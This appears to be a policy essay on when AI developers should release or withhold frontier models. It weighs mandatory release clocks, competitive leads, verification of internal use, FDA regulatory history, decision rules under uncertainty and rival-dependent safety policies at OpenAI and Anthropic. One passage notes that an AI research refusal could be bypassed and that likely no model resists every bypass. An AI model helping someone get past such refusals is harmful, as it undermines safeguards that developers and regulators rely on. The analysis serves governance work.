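A ban on using models for research before release would reduce the harm a withheld model can do inside the company, which raises the break-even chance in the invented example. So a rule meant to get models released would also make withholding them safer. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right about the newest models, the rule would stop companies from using those models to build anything, and research would continue with older ones. AdamYedidia would welcome that, since he would rather see frontier progress stop.

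The danger in the proposal is that a company could release a model before its safeguards are ready. A 90-day clock doesn't require the company to wait for them, and each extra day spent on them delays the model's use in research. A company that rushes might lose more time than it saves if the government takes the model off sale, as it did with Fable 5 for 19 days. Still, someone other than the company should decide when a model is ready, because otherwise the rule will reward rushing.

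Public release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train their own models on its answers. Patel's remedy for the first problem is to have the model refuse to do AI research. That will work only until someone finds a way around the refusal, and Anthropic itself thinks that probably no model can resist every bypass. Rivals would learn less if they had to wait for a leak, so keeping a model internal does protect a lead, provided that nobody steals the weights.

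The 90-day wait itself would shorten that lead by less than 90 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. Researchers would need 90 days without it to do 75 days' worth of work with it, so each wait would delay them by 15 days, and four waits in a year would delay them by two months. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the leading closed American models are just over four months ahead of open-weight rivals, many of which are Chinese. On these numbers, a rule that applied only to American companies would use up about half the lead each year. If each new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay researchers by 45 days, and the lead would be gone in less than a year.

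Amodei thinks American companies have room for some delay. He puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. These gaps are a better argument for a law than for restraint by one company. Rodriguez points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. A law could remove that excuse for releases by American competitors, but not for releases by Chinese ones.

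### Whether outsiders could check

Brinton's and Patel's rules have an advantage over a wait that begins when training ends, because a public release date is easy to verify, while only the company knows when training ended. They also leave fewer decisions to officials. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan leaves out who would keep the regulator honest, and warned that large companies would end up writing the rules. Both objections would still apply to Patel's rule, but a regulator would have fewer chances to make mistakes.

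A company's internal use of the model is much harder to check. Staff who use it to repair shared training code may be both doing safety work and helping to build the next model, so even an honest company would struggle to apply Anthropic's exemption. The rule would also need to define what counts as the same model. dprkay suspects that some of the internal models on METR's chart are further-trained versions of models that Anthropic had already released. If each new version restarts the 90-day wait, a company could hardly ever use its latest one. If new versions don't restart the wait, the company could sell an early version, wait the 90 days and use a much stronger version for research.

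Fable shows how much such details would matter. It went on sale on 9 June, so under Patel's rule Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 to build its successor from 7 September, or from 26 September if the 19 days off sale did not count. Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview, which it never planned to release generally, to build a successor at all.

Outside evaluators could settle some of this. METR dated Anthropic's internal models and scored them alongside the public ones, which is most of what checking Brinton's rule would require. But before the report came out, Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Zvi adds that evaluators working inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also expects that a company trying to mislead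 the public could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much. An inspector would need records of which model ran on which research task, and those are among the records a company most wants to hide from its rivals.

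## How to decide when the counterfactual is unknown

The choice between permitting a new AI system and restricting it depends heavily on p, the chance that it would be released anyway, which is usually unknown. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because when a law slows approvals, nobody sees the drugs that companies would otherwise have sold. The best-known attempt to measure such a loss concerns an American law from 1962.

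### Peltzman's estimate of what drug regulation cost

Before 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had a limited time to object. In 1962, Congress also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what patients lost as a result.

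Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from how many prescriptions people bought, how much they spent on doctors, and how many drugs had already been introduced. It matched the ups and downs of that period well. Given the figures for later years, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Companies introduced about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

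Losing 25 drugs a year does little harm if the drugs are useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had often misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs would have dropped as doctors learned from experience. He compared the drugs' prices and market shares one year and four years after launch, and found hardly any drop. He concluded that the law had prevented very little waste and had cost patients a net $330 million to $400 million a year, about the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

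The article leaves out drug safety, although the thalidomide disaster helped get the law passed. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old rules, but companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way and that ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken it. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The 1962 law delayed sales, but it also brought supervision to trials that previously had almost none. Peltzman's figure doesn't count any injuries this prevented.

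The main criticism of his method is that other things changed at about the same time. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that companies may have already made the easier discoveries, that safety tests were becoming more elaborate, and that thalidomide had made doctors and companies wary. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

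Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They concluded that the American law had at least doubled the cost of a new drug, which accounts for a little over a third of the total rise. Their estimate is probably too low, because Britain also tightened its safety rules in 1963 and British companies developed many drugs with American buyers in mind.

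This criticism could change Peltzman's conclusion. According to Seidman's summary of his findings, the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million in weaker competition. If the law caused only a little over a third of the largest loss, that loss falls to roughly $110–150 million, and the net cost to perhaps $60–100 million. This adjustment is crude because the share applies to the cost of developing a drug, not to what patients lost. But a modest safety benefit could outweigh a net cost of that size.

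A later reply, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, questions whether the old market would have stayed as good as it was. It argues that without someone to set standards, cheap, poor trials drive out careful ones, and companies end up selling unsafe or ineffective drugs. The same could happen with AI if companies found that a thin test record was enough.

Peltzman also had trouble persuading officials that the missing drugs existed. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly asked him to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his argument depended as much on drugs nobody had developed. Nelson told him that, if so, his study was "totally useless".

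The pharmacologist William Wardell persuaded officials where a projection had not, by listing the drugs available in each country and examining the medical evidence for them. In 1974 an FDA official retracted the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing, and Wardell testified that the agency had improved. He wanted the FDA to rely more on releasing drugs and then monitoring patients, an approach close to supervised deployment, but he did not want to abolish the rules.

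### When p is only a range

In the invented example, permitting supervised use leads to 2.1 units of expected harm and restricting the system leads to 7p. Suppose a regulator knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Restricting then leads to between 0.7 and 4.2 units, from 1.4 less than permitting to 2.1 more. The regulator can't tell from these figures which choice is safer.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. One is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case harm. Another, called minimax regret, is to find the most by which each option could turn out worse than the alternative, and choose the option for which that amount is smallest. A third is to treat every value of p as equally likely. The table applies each rule when p could be anything from 0 to 1, with the figure for permitting first.

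| Rule | Basic example | With a 1% chance of unrecoverable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case harm | Permit (2.1 against 7) | Permit (12.1 against 14) |
| Minimax regret | Permit (2.1 against 4.9) | Restrict (12.1 against 1.9) |
| Every value of p equally likely | Permit (2.1 against 3.5) | Restrict (12.1 against 7) |

In the basic example, a regulator's maximum regret is 2.1 units if it permits the system and nobody would otherwise have released it, compared with 4.9 units if it restricts the system and release was certain. All three rules therefore favour permitting.

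With unrecoverable harm, the worst-case and minimax regret rules disagree. Permitting now results in a loss of 12.1 units, and restricting results in a loss of 14p. A regulator who looks only at the worst case still permits, because the loss from restricting could reach 14 units. A regulator who uses minimax regret restricts, because permitting could be 12.1 units worse than restricting, while restricting could be at most 1.9 units worse than permitting. Minimax regret seems better here, since the worst-case rule accepts a large certain loss to avoid a slightly larger one that may never happen.

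But minimax regret doesn't remove the need to estimate p. The loss from restricting rises in a straight line with p, so the rule always picks the option that is better at the midpoint of the range. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, a regulator using the rule acts as if p were 0.5. If the regulator is sure that p is at most 0.5, the midpoint is 0.25, which is below the break-even chance of 0.30, so the rule favors restricting. Two regulators can therefore follow the same rule and disagree because one considered a more extreme possibility. RAND's robust decision making, which also compares shortfalls, has the same weakness, since its results depend on which futures the analysts include.

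A regulator with many similar applicants can also permit some and restrict the rest. If it permits 70% of them, the largest possible regret is 1.47 units per system, which is less than if it treated them all alike. Choosing the 70% at random would also produce two comparable groups, so the regulator could learn something about p for the next decision.

### Imprecise probabilities and cluelessness

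Philosophers call a range such as 0.1 to 0.6 an imprecise probability when a person's evidence supports no single figure within it. The person can be confident that p is neither 0.01 nor 0.99 but have no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.4. The choice is easy when the same option is better at every value in the range. With unrecoverable harm in the example, the loss from restricting is between 1.4 and 8.4 units over this range and the loss from permitting is 12.1, so a regulator should restrict and doesn't need to narrow the range first.

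In the basic example, the range includes values on both sides of the break-even chance. On a common permissive view, either choice is then reasonable, because each is best for some value that the evidence allows. A more cautious view compares the worst expected harm of each option within the range. It favours permitting, which has a worst expected harm of 2.1 units, compared with 4.2 for not permitting. The permissive view better reflects how little the evidence settles, but in practice it lets a company reasonably pick the value of p that suits its interests, from the top of the range if it wants to release a system or from the bottom if it wants to keep the system to itself.

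The philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses a deeper version of this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road could change who meets whom, and so which people are born centuries later. Greaves argues that you can ignore those effects because nobody has any reason to expect them to be better or worse if you help. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, you have real reasons to expect both good and bad unforeseen effects from an option, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. For example, a charity that saves children's lives may also change the size of the population, for better or worse. Greaves considers imprecise probabilities as a way to represent this state of mind.

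The effect of permitting one AI system on other developers is complex in her sense. Permission may encourage rivals to hurry, or it may produce findings that make them more careful, and it would be a mistake to assume that these effects cancel out just because nobody can measure them. But the chance that a system would be released anyway is much easier to learn about than effects on people born centuries from now, because rivals' releases often answer the question within months.

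Suppose p in the example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. A regulator who has to choose without knowing which should permit, for an expected harm of 2.1 units. A regulator who finds out first can restrict if p is 0.1, for an expected harm of 0.7, and permit if it is 0.6, for an expected harm of 2.1. The average is then 1.4, so finding out p first prevents a third of the expected harm.

### When a developer's choice changes p

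So far we have treated p as a fixed fact to be estimated, but if developers watch one another, each one's decision affects the others. Suppose two careful companies have similar systems, and each can release its system under supervision or hold it back. If the rival releases, p is 0.6. If the rival holds back, p is 0.1 rather than zero, because someone else may still release an equivalent system. The table shows the expected harm from one company's decision.

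| | Rival releases | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases under supervision | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Company holds back | 4.2 | 0.7 |

A company that wants to minimise harm should do whatever its rival does. Both releasing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, since neither company can reduce harm by switching alone, but the expected harm is three times as high when both release. A company that is unsure what its rival will do should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the rival will too. Two companies that would both rather hold back can still both release because neither trusts the other to hold back.

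Profit makes this problem worse. If a company values the profit from release as much as avoiding 1 unit of harm, it holds back only if it is at least about 89% sure that its rival will too. If it values the profit at more than 1.4 units, it releases even when it is certain that the rival won't. Restraint is then no longer stable, and only an outside force such as a law can restore it.

A regulator and a company can reasonably reach different answers because a company takes its rival's behaviour as given, while a regulator with power over both can change it. If the regulator treats p as 0.6 because both companies say the other is about to release, it permits a situation it could have prevented. A national regulator facing a foreign rival is closer to the company's position, unless governments agree on limits and can check that others keep them.

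### Evidence that others will release it anyway

Developers are usually the ones who say that a rival will release an equivalent system, and they usually gain if others believe them. Their claim may still be true. Anthropic predicted that rivals would soon match Claude Mythos Preview, and they did, if anything sooner than it expected.

The rivals' releases don't fully show what would have happened without Anthropic's decision. GPT-5.5 came out so soon after Anthropic announced its restriction that it must have been largely finished by then, so it would have existed anyway, though the restriction may have affected its launch date. Whether a rival's system is equivalent also depends on how well its safeguards work, which is much harder to check than a launch date.

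Anthropic's later pause on releasing new frontier models was closer to a test of the two-company game. Its main rivals kept releasing models in November, which suggests that the pause did not lead them to hold back, at least within a few weeks. But OpenAI and Google may have had safer models than the ones Anthropic was withholding, so their releases may not have been equivalent. Anthropic also explained its reasons publicly only on 30 November, which left rivals little time to respond to them.

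A developer's claim that an equivalent system would be available anyway is most credible when that system is already on sale and outsiders have compared the two. It is much less credible when the developer is predicting a rival's release and is the only one to judge whether the two systems are equivalent.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that could help cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Its section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to lower these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

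Several conditions limit this. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's system exists, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI repeated most of these conditions in a public post about the update.

The clause is stricter than a general claim that others will release a system anyway, because it depends on something a rival has already done. In the example, p would then be 1 instead of a guess of 0.6. The clause also makes some sense as a way to reduce harm, because if attackers can already use an unprotected model, strict limits on a protected one mostly inconvenience honest users.

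Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism. One problem is that it allows safeguards to fall close to the level of the least careful developer. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above a reckless rival's, other companies with similar clauses can follow, without anyone acting in bad faith.

Counting only marginal risk also hides the total risk. Suppose each developer's model has a separate 10% chance of enabling a disaster. The first model creates a 10% risk, and the second raises it to 19%. The tenth raises it only from 61% to 65%, so its developer can truthfully say it adds very little. Together, though, the ten releases make a disaster more likely than not. Each later model would add less risk if all the models had the same weaknesses, but a second model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try.

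OpenAI also judges whether it has met its own conditions. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the same framework, that group is to consider the risk from other developers' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce that it has done so. Rivals' behaviour could therefore influence a decision without anyone invoking the clause that requires an announcement.

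Anthropic changed its policy in a similar direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced an automatic trigger with a more flexible approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published safety plans and risk reports with outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

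Anthropic's defence resembles the argument in the two-company game. PC Gamer quotes the policy as warning that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The defence holds if rivals are certain to release, because in the example holding back then causes 7 units of harm and releasing under supervision causes 2.1.

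The weakness of this defence is that the old pledge may itself have affected p. A company deciding whether to hold back needs to be fairly sure that its rivals will too, and a public promise to pause is one of the few things that could reassure it. Dropping the promise makes restraint by others less likely, even if the company that dropped it stays careful. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview and paused releases after dropping the pledge, but a rival in March 2026 could not have counted on either decision.

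A conditional pledge could keep some of the benefit. A company could promise to pause if named rivals also pause and let outsiders verify it. The company would lose little if the rivals refused, and the pledge would remove the excuse that nobody else is willing. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, sets out when the company may do less and never commits it to doing more.

### Ways of estimating p

The most direct evidence comes from what rivals did after a developer held a system back. An analyst can record the date of each restriction, the date when an equivalent system became available and how well that system was protected. Any estimate of p, the chance of release anyway, should specify a length of time, because p grows as a restriction continues. Suppose open-weight rivals catch up after four to seven months, the range AISI estimated for cyber abilities, and every point in that range is equally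 likely. Then p is zero for the first four months and passes the break-even value of 0.30 shortly before the end of the fifth. If rivals instead take five and a half months on average, but those that haven't caught up have the same chance of doing so each month, p passes 0.30 after about two months. A few dozen recorded cases could show which pattern is more accurate.

Researchers can also learn from staggered rollouts. If a company launches a system in some places three months before others, they can find out what share of people in the later places used a rival's system or found a way to reach the restricted one. That share is a reasonable estimate of p for those users. The same data would show how much harm each group suffered. Choosing the launch order at random would make the comparison much stronger, since companies tend to launch first where demand is highest or rules are loosest.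 Medicine has a similar problem, since patients who can't get a new drug may turn to treatments that no regulator has checked.

A staggered rollout gives a useful comparison only if the early launch does not affect the places that wait. The British drug industry was an imperfect control because its companies also sold to Americans, and AI systems spread much more easily than pills. Launching city by city suits driverless taxis well. It suits chatbots less, because users can share answers across borders and companies usually update every region at once, and it is impossible for a model whose weights are published.

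Developers' plans can help when there are no past cases to count. Companies announce release dates, apply for permits and tell investors what they intend to sell. Some of these statements are reliable. For example, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the time it had announced. Other announcements are partly advertising, so a regulator should give more weight to plans that are expensive to abandon, such as those backed by a signed supply contract or a permit application that states a fleet size. It could also ask companies for their plans in confidence, although a company seeking permission has a reason to exaggerate how soon its rivals will be ready.

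The regulator should write down its estimate of p, and the period it covers, before each decision, whatever method it uses. If it gives each of ten restricted systems a 30% chance that an equivalent will be released within six months, and equivalents of eight are released in that time, its estimates are too low and it should start permitting more trials. It can check its estimates this way only for systems it restricts, because once it permits a system, rivals may copy it or respond to it. This is another reason to decide a few cases by lottery, as long as the systems involved can do no unrecoverable harm.
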